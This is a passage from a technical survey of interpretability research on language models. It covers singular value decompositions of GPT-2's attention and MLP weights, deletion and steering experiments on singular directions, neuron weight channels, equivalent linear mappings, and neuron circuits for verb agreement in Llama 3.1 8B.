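The instructions to GPT-3 may explain part of this difference. One of their worked examples presented a list of commas, brackets and words such as "the" and "of" as having a theme, and gave the answer that most of them were prepositions. This may have led GPT-3 to accept the lists of common tokens that people had rejected for the first vector. It doesn't explain why GPT-3's labels showed no decline at lower ranks.

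Another example given to GPT-3 labeled a list as having no shared meaning, although ten of its fifteen tokens, including "balloon", "Wings" and "FAA", have to do with flight or the air. Those ten make up 67 percent of the list, just below the cut-off for the hand labels. Many lists are this close to the cut-off, so the percentage of readable vectors depends heavily on where it is set. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes, and its answers changed with the number and type of examples. The increase in readable vectors with depth is more reliable because it appears in both sets of labels.

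### Two signs and close singular values

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, but each end of its word list can have its own theme. Reversing (1, 0) in the small example moves "ice" to the top of the list and "fire" to the bottom. Millidge and Black found the same opposition between fire and ice in head 3 of block 22. More often, the two ends covered different aspects of one subject. The first vector almost always had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other.

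An OV matrix is linear, so the head writes along u if the source vector has a positive component along v, and along −u if the component is negative. A label based on one list therefore covers only half of what the head can write with that vector.

Close singular values cause a different problem, which is that the individual vectors become almost arbitrary, as in the pentagon. One reader objected that nearly all the singular values in a plot for an OV matrix seemed to be about 10 or about 0. Millidge and Black replied that the sudden drop after the 64th value had dominated the plot's scale. In a corrected plot, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause this problem.

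This only partly answers the objection. If the values decline evenly from 10 to 0.6 over 64 steps, each is about 4 percent smaller than the one before, and the gaps shrink from about 0.4 at the top to less than 0.03 at the bottom. A small change to the weights could still mix neighbouring vectors, especially the lower ones. An easy test would be to add a little noise to the matrix and see which lists survive. In a head such as head 10, mixtures of neighbouring vectors might be just as readable as the originals, so readable lists do not prove that the vectors are stable.

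Most of the lower-ranked vectors remain unexplained. The OV lists often began to deteriorate around the 30th vector, and the MLP lists were mostly unreadable by about the 100th of 1,024. These vectors may still matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that both the smallest and the largest singular values of trained transformers differ clearly from those expected of random matrices. The corresponding singular vectors also overlap considerably with the principal directions of the model's activations, which suggests that the model learned something in the lower-ranked vectors that the word lists do not capture.

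### Deleting single vectors

A singular vector can be deleted by subtracting its term from the matrix:

W′ = W − s u vᵀ

Millidge and Black deleted the vector for fire from head 3 of block 22, leaving the other terms unchanged, and gave GPT-2 a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. The log probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted the head's other vectors. Deleting the vector they had labelled "ice" raised the log probability of "fire". The word lists were therefore of some use in predicting the model's behaviour, at least for this prompt.

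The deletions rarely changed what the model did overall. Millidge and Black think this is because many heads and MLP blocks do similar work, so the others still do it when one vector is removed from one of them. Changing the model's behaviour reliably would require finding and deleting many vectors together. Deleting a vector also affects the word lists at both of its ends, even when the edit is aimed at only one.

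They also turned a set of words into a direction and searched the model for singular vectors whose cosine similarity with it was above 0.15. Words about fire led to the right vector. However, when they built a direction from a singular vector's own top tokens, its similarity with the original vector was only about 0.5, and they did not know why. At that similarity, the direction accounts for only a quarter of the original's squared length. Either the list of tokens leaves out a large part of the vector, or the conversion from words to directions loses it.

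### How well the lists predict effects on the output

Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix shows the vector's effect on the output only if later blocks do not act on it. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. They divided the columns of each output matrix into groups and computed the singular vectors of each group. They added these vectors to the residual stream and measured the average change in the logits over up to eight short texts. They then compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking in the word list.

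For MLP blocks, the rank correlation was near zero in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. For attention, it was 0.75 in the last layer and mostly lower in earlier layers. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, the unreadable lists in its early blocks may be a fault of the readout. An early vector could have a clear function that shows up in the vocabulary only after later blocks have processed it.

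They also measured how much of what a layer writes on real text lies along its singular vectors. In the MLP blocks they list, an average singular vector of the whole matrix accounted for 1.2 to 1.6 percent of the squared length, after subtracting the share of a random direction. They concluded from these low shares that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly, but their default settings give 36 perpendicular vectors per matrix, which together would cover about half of what the layer writes. The vectors from groups of columns accounted for 11 to 17 percent each in all but the last layer. Thirty-six such shares add up to several times the total, so many of these vectors must point in nearly the same direction.

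A word can also rank high on a list without the model using it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. In a model this small, they could calculate how strongly each token directly promotes every possible next token and measure how removing that connection affects the loss.

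The token "IN" most strongly promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The connection exists because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, and strengthening useful pairs of tokens also strengthens some useless ones. It does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by their effect on the output instead of their size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and sensible capitalised endings replaced it, including the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

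Strong connections are not always misleading. For one direction that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections promoted Chinese characters, and removing them made the predictions worse. For another that responds to the ends of French words, the strongest connections were to Arabic script and either had little effect or harmed the predictions. The researchers could see this difference only by running the model on text, a step that Millidge and Black's method is designed to avoid. GPT-2 medium has about 49 tokens per dimension, compared with 16 in the small model, so there is at least as much reason to expect useless words on its lists.

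### Detectors and effectors

The word list for a writing direction does not show when the model writes in that direction. For an attention head, the paired reading direction v partly shows this, and it can have its own word list. *From Weights to Concepts* treats each pair in CLIP's heads as one direction that the head reads and another that it writes. But whether the head attends to a particular token depends on other matrices.

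This is harder for an MLP block. The SVD of the output matrix pairs each writing direction with a pattern over the 4,096 neurons, and the SVD of the input matrix pairs each reading direction with another. These patterns have no direct translation into words. Because the nonlinear function lies between the two matrices, a reading direction about politics may not lead to a writing direction about politics.

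*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) treats each singular term of an MLP matrix as a "detector-effector unit", with the input direction v as the detector and the output direction u as the effector. If u lies in the residual stream, the unit adds s(v · x)(u · e) to a token's logit, where s is the singular value, x is the matrix's input and e is the token's unembedding vector. This ignores later blocks and the final normalisation. A word list reflects only u · e, so even a unit with a coherent list contributes nothing on text where v · x is zero.

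Their method, Subspace Contribution Analysis, measures how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, it identified the most important units orders of magnitude faster than methods that require training an additional network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It also ranks units by what they do on a given input, which singular values do not measure. The direct contribution leaves out whatever later blocks do with a unit's output, and Manvi and Tajreen's results suggest that this omission matters most in early layers.

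### Splitting a neuron's list into channels

Millidge and Black gave up on neurons because their lists mixed several subjects. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, instead split the weights of each neuron into several vectors, each with a clearer list. They measure clarity by the kurtosis of the token scores z,

K = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

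where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. If one token in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, K is about 98. If half of them score 1, K is only 1.

Other researchers had already identified neurons in two language models that each promote a single concept. Their median kurtosis was higher than the kurtosis of 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95 percent in the other.

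The method, ROTATE, starts with a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a list with a few strong tokens, the second keeps v close to the neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. The program then masks the tokens that stand out most and repeats the search, which needs no text. After 50 rounds, the resulting vectors, called channels, can be combined into a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original weights.

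Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They had a language model describe each channel, then write texts that fit the description and neutral texts for comparison. The neuron responded significantly more to the fitting texts for 46 to 71 percent of channels, depending on the layer. The figure was 33 to 49 percent for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline.

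They also removed single channels from the neurons' output weights. To see what a weight vector stood for, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and recorded the output. Removing a channel made its top tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made them slightly more frequent, so each channel seems to have its own effect.

Combined descriptions of a neuron's channels were most useful for moderate activations. On the texts ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activate a neuron, a language model judge preferred these descriptions to those from a leading activation-based method in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. On the top texts, the combined descriptions nearly tied with descriptions based on both activating texts and word lists. This fits the evidence from image classifiers that a neuron's strongest activations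 poorly represent the rest of its range.

The evaluation relied on data more than the search did. The language model that described the channels saw texts that activate them as well as their top tokens, so the tests do not show that word lists alone are enough to describe a channel. Because the search maximises the property that makes a list look clean, only the experiments on the neurons' behaviour count as evidence. Still, the results weaken the argument that neurons must be the wrong units because their lists are mixed. Avrahamy and colleagues compared channels mainly with SAE features, so it is unclear whether channels are better than singular vectors. There are also many more channels than singular vectors to read, with up to 50 for each weight vector of each neuron.

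### One linear map for each input

All these lists come from fixed weights. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) instead decomposes everything a language model does to one input. This extends the idea behind Szymanski and colleagues' switched projections, in which a ReLU network becomes linear once the set of active neurons is fixed. Current language models also use smoother functions, normalisation and attention, so fixing the active neurons is not enough to make them linear.

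Golden writes each of these operations as A(x)x, where A(x) depends on the input, and then freezes A(x) at its value for the given text. For example, the activation function x · sigmoid(x) outputs 1.76 at x = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.88. Freezing the sigmoid turns the function into 0.88x, which is still correct at x = 2 but gives 0.88 at x = 1, where the correct output is 0.73. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.09, and multiplying the input by it gives 2.18 instead of the correct 1.76.

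In attention, Golden freezes the proportions in which a head attends to the tokens, and in normalisation the factor by which it rescales the vector. The model's final vector y then becomes a sum with one matrix for each input token:

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

In models with up to 14 billion weights, the sum matched the real output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The matrices must be recomputed for every input, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B.

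Each matrix has its own SVD, and both sets of singular vectors can be turned into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output vectors gave possible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input vectors gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the text. As in GPT-2's weights, the first output vector often gave common words, but here they suited the context. For the phrase "To see", the lists from both Llama and Qwen 3 began with "the" and "a". Among the intermediate layers, only those near the end of the network gave intelligible lists.

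Golden also found that a few singular vectors account for most of each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the first token of 100 short phrases, the stable rank averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so the first singular component accounted for roughly 94 percent of the sum of the squared weights in Llama and 99 percent in Qwen.

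The near-perfect reconstruction does not by itself show that the matrices explain the model. For any function with output y at a non-zero input x, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also reproduces y exactly, but it has only one singular term and reveals nothing about how the function works. Golden's matrices are more informative because they are built from the model's weights, but they depend on which parts one chooses to freeze. A frozen attention pattern, for example, shows what a head copied from each token but not why it attended to that token.

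To test whether the matrices capture meaning, Golden computed one from an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" and blended its output into the model's processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the bridge in a sentence about hiking in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B mentioned it in one about a Broadway show. These three pilot examples show that the matrix carries the concept into new contexts, although it reproduces the model's computation exactly only for the text it came from.

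## Singular directions inside GPT-2's attention heads

Millidge and Black found no themes in the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. Later researchers learned more from these matrices by running a model on prompts and measuring how strongly the tokens respond along each singular direction. Most of them used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers.

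### Why the SVD suits attention heads

To score how strongly one token should attend to another, a head turns the first token's vector x into a query of 64 numbers, W_Q x, and the other token's vector y into a key, W_K y. Leaving out biases, the score is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀΩy, with Ω = W_QᵀW_K

No nonlinear function acts separately on the 64 numbers in a query or key, and rotating all the queries and keys by the same 64 by 64 matrix leaves every score unchanged, so a head's internal coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Only the product Ω matters, which has 768 rows and columns but at most 64 nonzero singular values. The same is true of a head's output-value (OV) matrix. The softmax applied to the scores compares tokens with one another and doesn't single out any coordinate. The main objection to decomposing the weights of VGG-16, that a ReLU acts on each channel,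 does not apply here.

### The indirect object task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. The model has to find the two names and choose the one that appears only once. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the main heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) builds on three groups of these heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this information to reduce later attention to "John". Name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

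### A mask for every direction

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked whether a single head does several jobs along different singular directions. They first folded the biases into the matrices by adding a constant 1 to every input vector and extra entries for the biases to each matrix. They then took the SVD of every query-key, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and gave each term a mask m between 0 and 1:

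m₁s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In a query-key matrix, a mask of 0 deletes the term. In the other matrices, the mask m mixes the term's usual input x with the input x′ from a corrupted prompt, which is a similar sentence with a different correct answer. The term then receives mx + (1 − m)x′. With a mask of 0, it still produces a typical output, but the output contains no information from the real sentence.

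Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ pₘ) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

where p stands for the original model's probabilities for the next token and pₘ for the masked model's. The KL divergence is 0 if the two agree and grows as they differ, and λ sets how strongly training favours small masks.

Ahmad and colleagues learned separate masks for three tasks. In the gender-pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a two-digit number above 14. "Same answer" in the table is their term "exact match", apparently the share of prompts on which the masked and full models agree.

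| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Same answer | Accuracy, masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not reported |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% / 77% |

The masked model comes close to the original on the pronoun task, but on the greater-than task it matches the original's answer only a third of the time. Any later year is correct in that task, so many of the answers that differ may also be right.

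The result is less simple than it looks from the percentages, because GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions by this count. The masks keep roughly 3,200 of them for indirect objects, 1,800 for years and 1,200 for pronouns. A direction counts as kept if its mask value is above 0.01.

The masks agree with earlier work on which heads perform the task. On the indirect-object task, query-key mask values were higher on average in the name movers and related heads than in other heads.

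### What directions in the name movers respond to

Ahmad and colleagues examined three directions in the query-key matrix of head 9.6. Direction 7 separates names from actions. It adds an average of 3.5 to the scores of names such as "Jerry" and subtracts 4.4 from those of words such as "went" and "gave". Direction 28, whose mask is 0.97, responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. "Kevin" gets 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. The researchers call this direction a signal of how salient an entity is. But it does not respond only to names, since the word "and" gets between 2.9 and 3.9, more than some second mentions of names.

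Direction 1 gives the first token of the text a far higher score than any other. The researchers describe this as detecting the start of a sequence and found similar directions in other heads and tasks. According to *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024), heads normally attend to the first token when they should leave a token's vector mostly unchanged. The direction may therefore work as an off switch for the head and have little to do with the start of the sequence.

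In head 9.9, one direction scores the second mention of a name 2.3 points lower on average than the first, which would help the model avoid the repeated name. In head 10.0, direction 20 favours the indirect object in only 54 to 59 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for choosing between the two names at random.

These descriptions cover 13 directions in three heads. *Beyond Components* states in its abstract that some directions "remain challenging to interpret fully", but doesn't report how many of the surviving directions the researchers tried to interpret or how often they failed.

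### Changing "he" to "she"

For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues studied what heads write to the residual stream. They turned the output directions of OV matrices into word lists, as Millidge and Black had done, and measured how strongly each direction was active in sentences about men and women. One direction in head 9.7 promotes "he" and "his". Its average activation is 0.115 in sentences about men and −0.453 in sentences about women.

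The activations matter because the list of words a direction promotes can be misleading. A direction in head 11.7 has a singular value of 22, more than twice that of any other direction in the paper's table, and promotes "her" and "She". But its average activation is 0.755 in masculine sentences and 0.774 in feminine ones, so it carries almost no information about gender, and its mask is close to 0.

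The corrupted sentence activates this direction about as strongly as the real one does, so substituting one input for the other doesn't make the predictions worse. This mask therefore doesn't show that the model can work without the direction. Deleting the direction would remove a constant push towards feminine words and might well change the predictions. The masks on OV and MLP matrices find directions that distinguish the real prompt from the corrupted one, which may be only some of the directions the task requires.

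To test whether the gender directions affect the output, the researchers replaced each direction's activation a with its average a′ for the opposite gender, by adding

(a′ − a)sv

to the final vector in the residual stream. Here s is the singular value and v the output direction. For head 9.7 in a typical masculine sentence, this adds (−0.453 − 0.115) × 8.87, or about −5, times the direction that promotes "he".

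Swapping all the gender directions changed 83.5 percent of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7 percent of its "she" predictions to "he". With changes twice as large, the figures were 100 and 67 percent. With changes at least five times as large, all the predictions of both pronouns flipped.

The interventions flip pronouns "with perfect accuracy", as the paper states, only when the changes are enlarged. Enlarged changes are weaker evidence about how the model works, because adding enough of any vector that promotes "she" will eventually produce "she". The swaps at normal size show that the directions account for much of the pronoun choice in masculine sentences but leave most feminine sentences unexplained. The researchers also added the change at the end of the model, so the experiment doesn't measure any effect the directions have through later blocks.

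### Several directions for the same digits

In the greater-than task, many directions attend to the same token, the last two digits of the first year. In head 9.1, direction 31 gives this token its highest score in every prompt, and direction 3 does so in 99.8 percent of them. Both have masks of 1. Direction 26 also does so in 91 percent of prompts, but its mask is only 0.00003. Head 6.9 has two directions that each do so in 83 percent of prompts, one with a mask of 0.15 and the other near 0.

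Ahmad and colleagues see this redundancy as a way to make the model more reliable. It also means that a sparse mask can leave out directions the original model uses, because the penalty on the masks encourages keeping only as many as the output requires. The directions also show only where the heads attend, not how the model favours years after 1314 over earlier ones.

### How one head affects another

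Merullo and colleagues used the SVD to find out how the inhibition heads influence name mover 9.9. An earlier measure of the connection between two heads is the composition score

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where W₁ is the matrix that writes to the residual stream, W₂ the matrix that reads from it, and ‖W‖ the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. When they applied it to whole matrices, heads known to work together scored no higher than random pairs.

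They then split W₁ into its singular terms and scored each one separately. The singular value cancels out, so the score measures only how strongly the later head reads the direction in which the earlier one writes. For each inhibition head, one or two of the 64 terms stood out. In head 8.6, one term scored five standard deviations above the average. Meller and Berkouk linked VGG's layers in a similar way, but they ignored the ReLU in between, whereas here the earlier head writes directly to the residual stream that the later one reads.

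Merullo and colleagues measured the effect of these terms with an inhibition score, which is name mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring term lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent in most of the inhibition heads, but had little effect in head 7.3. Keeping only the best term in every inhibition head preserved an average score of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the unaltered model. The size of a term's singular value was a poor guide to its importance, since keeping only the term with the largest one left a score of just 0.04.

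They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one singular vector. A negative multiple made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and a positive one made it avoid the second. The direction therefore encodes the position of the name to avoid, whatever the names are, and both of its signs are meaningful. Vectors from random heads and from unrelated terms did not have this effect.

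Steering a model along a direction can mislead, because the added vector may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by swapping the activations along the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts. On average, the swap removed 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the correct name over the other. The directions therefore carry much of the signal, but the swap reversed the model's choice in only 35 percent of cases. In earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, a vector optimised for this purpose reversed it in 45 percent.

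The same directions also affect a task in which a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a new order, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition directions to values that steer attention to the correct object's position. This raised accuracy with three objects from 64 to 86 percent. They chose the values using the position of the correct answer, so the improvement shows that the directions control which object the model selects, not that the model can find the right one. With nine or ten objects, the regions of values corresponding to different positions became small and fragmented, and the intervention helped less.

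The method found no dominant term in the connection between a head that attends to the previous token and a later head that uses its output to continue repeated sequences. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, one inhibition head did act mainly through a single term.

### An attention score as a sum of 64 terms

As in the toy network, the SVD splits a head's attention score into a sum with one term for each pair of singular vectors. Franco and Crovella studied these sums in GPT-2 small, where each has 64 terms. Many terms are small or cancel one another. The researchers define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is at most zero, and the signal as the rest. If the terms were 6, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would be noise, since they add up to −1. The signal would be 6 + 5 = 11, close to the full score of 10.

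In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. This was also true of ordinary text unrelated to the indirect object task. Each head tended to use the same directions whenever it attended strongly to a token, and quite different ones when it did not. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one direction. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used many, as expected of a head that must compare whole tokens.

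A small number of terms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule lets positive and negative terms cancel. If 64 terms are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, and their sum is one standard deviation above zero, the largest four or so are enough to reach that sum. We need a comparison to know whether singular directions give unusually short sums.

Franco and Crovella used the signals to trace the indirect object task backwards from the name movers. For each head, they looked for earlier heads that write along the directions in its signal, then repeated the search from those heads. The connections that appeared most often involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads that could have appeared. When they used the full vectors instead of the signals, the trace missed most of the known heads.

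Removing a signal from an earlier head's output usually lowered the model's preference for the correct name, and strengthening the signal usually raised it. These changes barely altered the residual stream, and the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999. However, removing some signals to head 9.6 reduced its attention, as expected, but improved the model's answers.

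As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen singular directions from outside the signal. This is a lenient test, because the method had already classified those directions as noise. It shows that the method can separate important singular directions from unimportant ones, but it doesn't show that singular directions are better than other directions.

### Results in GPT-2 and Pythia from 2026

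After showing that singular vectors can align with features in a toy network, Franco and colleagues looked for short sums in language models. They used relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends on differences between scores. To measure how evenly the terms c contribute, they used

S = (average of |c|)² / (average of c²)

which is 1 if all 64 terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero.

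In Pythia-160M, S fell during training for the heads involved in the indirect object task. By the end, one to four singular directions were typically enough to reach a head's relative attention, although in some heads the contributions remained spread out. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so a few large singular values do not alone explain why so few directions were enough. In GPT-2, most heads also needed few directions on 128 prompts, although the number varied with the head's function.

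In a control for Pythia, randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values made the fall in S disappear. This is better evidence than the count of terms because it shows that the model's tokens line up with the trained singular vectors in a way they don't with random ones.

The directions in a short sum may not have clear meanings. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more precise tracing method called ACC++. It takes what each earlier component writes along each singular direction and removes the most influential of these contributions one by one until a head's attention to a token falls below a threshold. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, ACC++ traced an average of 154 connections, compared with 639 for the previous method. Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

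A language model then described each signal, based on token pairs from general text that produce it strongly. A language model also judged whether each description fitted those pairs better than random ones. The descriptions passed a statistical test for only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Passing means only that a description does better than chance. The judge's median accuracy was 70 percent in GPT-2 and 60 percent in Gemma, compared with 76 percent in earlier work on sparse autoencoder features.

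ACC++ also showed that the same head can use different information in different sentences. When the repeated name comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to it. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals for the two orders point in partly opposite directions, which fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that reversing a direction changes which position the name mover avoids. Ahmad and colleagues could not have detected this difference because they learned one mask for all the prompts in a task.

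### Whether the network itself uses these divisions

A mask can scale singular directions but cannot rotate them. Suppose a network stores one feature along (0.8, 0.6) in the plane of two singular directions. The mask can keep either direction or both, but it cannot isolate the feature. If it keeps both, each will respond to the feature, and a researcher may describe two functions where the network has one. Directions 7 and 28 of head 9.6 both respond to names, so they could be an example. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they have no formal reason to assume each direction is a separate function.

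The opposite mistake is also possible. In the toy network with more target pairs than dimensions, the weakest pairs shared one singular vector. A mask would keep that vector as a single unit, although it served several purposes.

Comparing the SVD with other exact decompositions of the same head would be a stricter test. We can multiply W_Q and W_K by any 64 by 64 rotation R without changing Ω. If qₖ and kₖ are the kth rows of RW_Q and RW_K, written as columns, then

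Ω = q₁k₁ᵀ + q₂k₂ᵀ + … + q₆₄k₆₄ᵀ

Every choice of R splits the same attention scores into a sum of 64 terms. A researcher could test whether the SVD gives shorter sums or sparser masks by counting the terms needed, or training masks, for many random choices of R. The rotation control in Pythia differs because it changes Ω itself, and therefore the scores. Ahmad and colleagues write that their learned masks had a much lower KL divergence than the largest singular directions or a "random SVD" baseline, but they give no figures for either baseline and do not explain how they built the random SVD.

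## Circuits of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Neurons in MLP blocks are more plausible units of analysis than the arbitrary coordinates inside an attention head, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron. Arora and colleagues have made the strongest recent case for using them. They found that about 200 neurons account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers had adopted because neurons seemed too messy, did no better.

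### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE directions, and its edges show which units influence which others. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fix every node outside it at its average activation and see whether the model still behaves as before. They measure the behaviour by m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The two scores are

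faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C the model with only the circuit working, M∖C the model with everything except the circuit working, and ∅ the model with all the nodes at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with all the nodes at their averages. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Completeness is needed because a network may contain two copies of the same mechanism. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful, but removing it would change m little.

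The sentences come from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are" rather than "is", and "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb. Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes by their estimated effect on m in 300 pairs, kept the top k, and computed the two scores on 40 other pairs.

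A circuit of neurons leaves the attention heads working normally. In the sentence about the athlete, the heads have to carry the subject's number to the last token, and the circuit does not explain how.

### Before and after the output matrix

Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and its output matrix turns their activations into 4,096 numbers. Earlier circuit studies treated these output numbers as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output matrix, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

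They suspect this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. One neuron writes a vector that can have non-zero entries in all 4,096 positions, so preserving its effect can require many output coordinates. The estimated effects fit this explanation. A few activation nodes had very large effects, and the top activation nodes came from all depths of the model. Effects were more even among the output nodes, with the top ones concentrated in the last two layers.

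The result resembles the rotation experiment on AlexNet, in which random mixtures of neurons matched fewer concepts than individual neurons did. But the output matrix also compresses 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so the basis is not the only difference in this comparison.

### From integrated gradients to RelP

Measuring each node's effect directly would mean running the model again for every node. Arora and colleagues first estimated the effects with integrated gradients, which Melander and colleagues also used for image classifiers. For a node with activation v in the original sentence and v′ in its partner, the estimate is

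(v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v

where the average covers ten steps between v′ and v. Each step requires a backward pass through the model to compute the derivatives. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE directions.

RelP, short for relevance patching, closed the remaining gap with a single backward pass. It multiplies v − v′ by a derivative computed in a simplified copy of the model, built as follows:

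1. In each normalisation step, the factor that rescales the vector stays fixed at its value for the current sentence.
2. In each attention head, the proportions in which it attends to the tokens stay fixed.
3. In the activation function x · sigmoid(x), the sigmoid stays fixed.
4. Where the model multiplies two signals, as in Llama's gated neurons, each derivative counts only half.

Golden froze the same parts to write a language model as one matrix per input token. At x = 2, the correct output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives this value, while the ordinary derivative gives 2.18 and integrated gradients with ten steps from 0 gives 1.82.

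The fourth rule prevents double counting. If the two signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The derivative of the product with respect to the first signal is 2, so the first signal's share is 3 × 2 = 6. The second signal's share is also 2 × 3 = 6. The shares add up to 12, twice the product, so RelP halves each one.

Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the nodes, and computed faithfulness and completeness on the original model. The simplified model freezes the attention proportions, so it gives no credit to a neuron whose only effect is to change where a later head attends. If such neurons had been essential for verb agreement, the circuits would have failed the test on the original model.

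In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates with the effects of real interventions. On the task of naming the indirect object, they replaced activations with those from a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary derivatives. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. In Arora and colleagues' results on a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, RelP did about as well on average as a method based on ordinary derivatives. Its advantage seems to depend on which parts of the model one ranks.

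### How neurons compare with SAE directions

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were close to perfect on both scores. SAE directions for MLP outputs improved only slightly with the new method, and those for the residual stream did not improve. The ranking of neurons also worked when activations were compared with zero instead of with those on a partner sentence, which is useful for behaviours that have no obvious counterpart.

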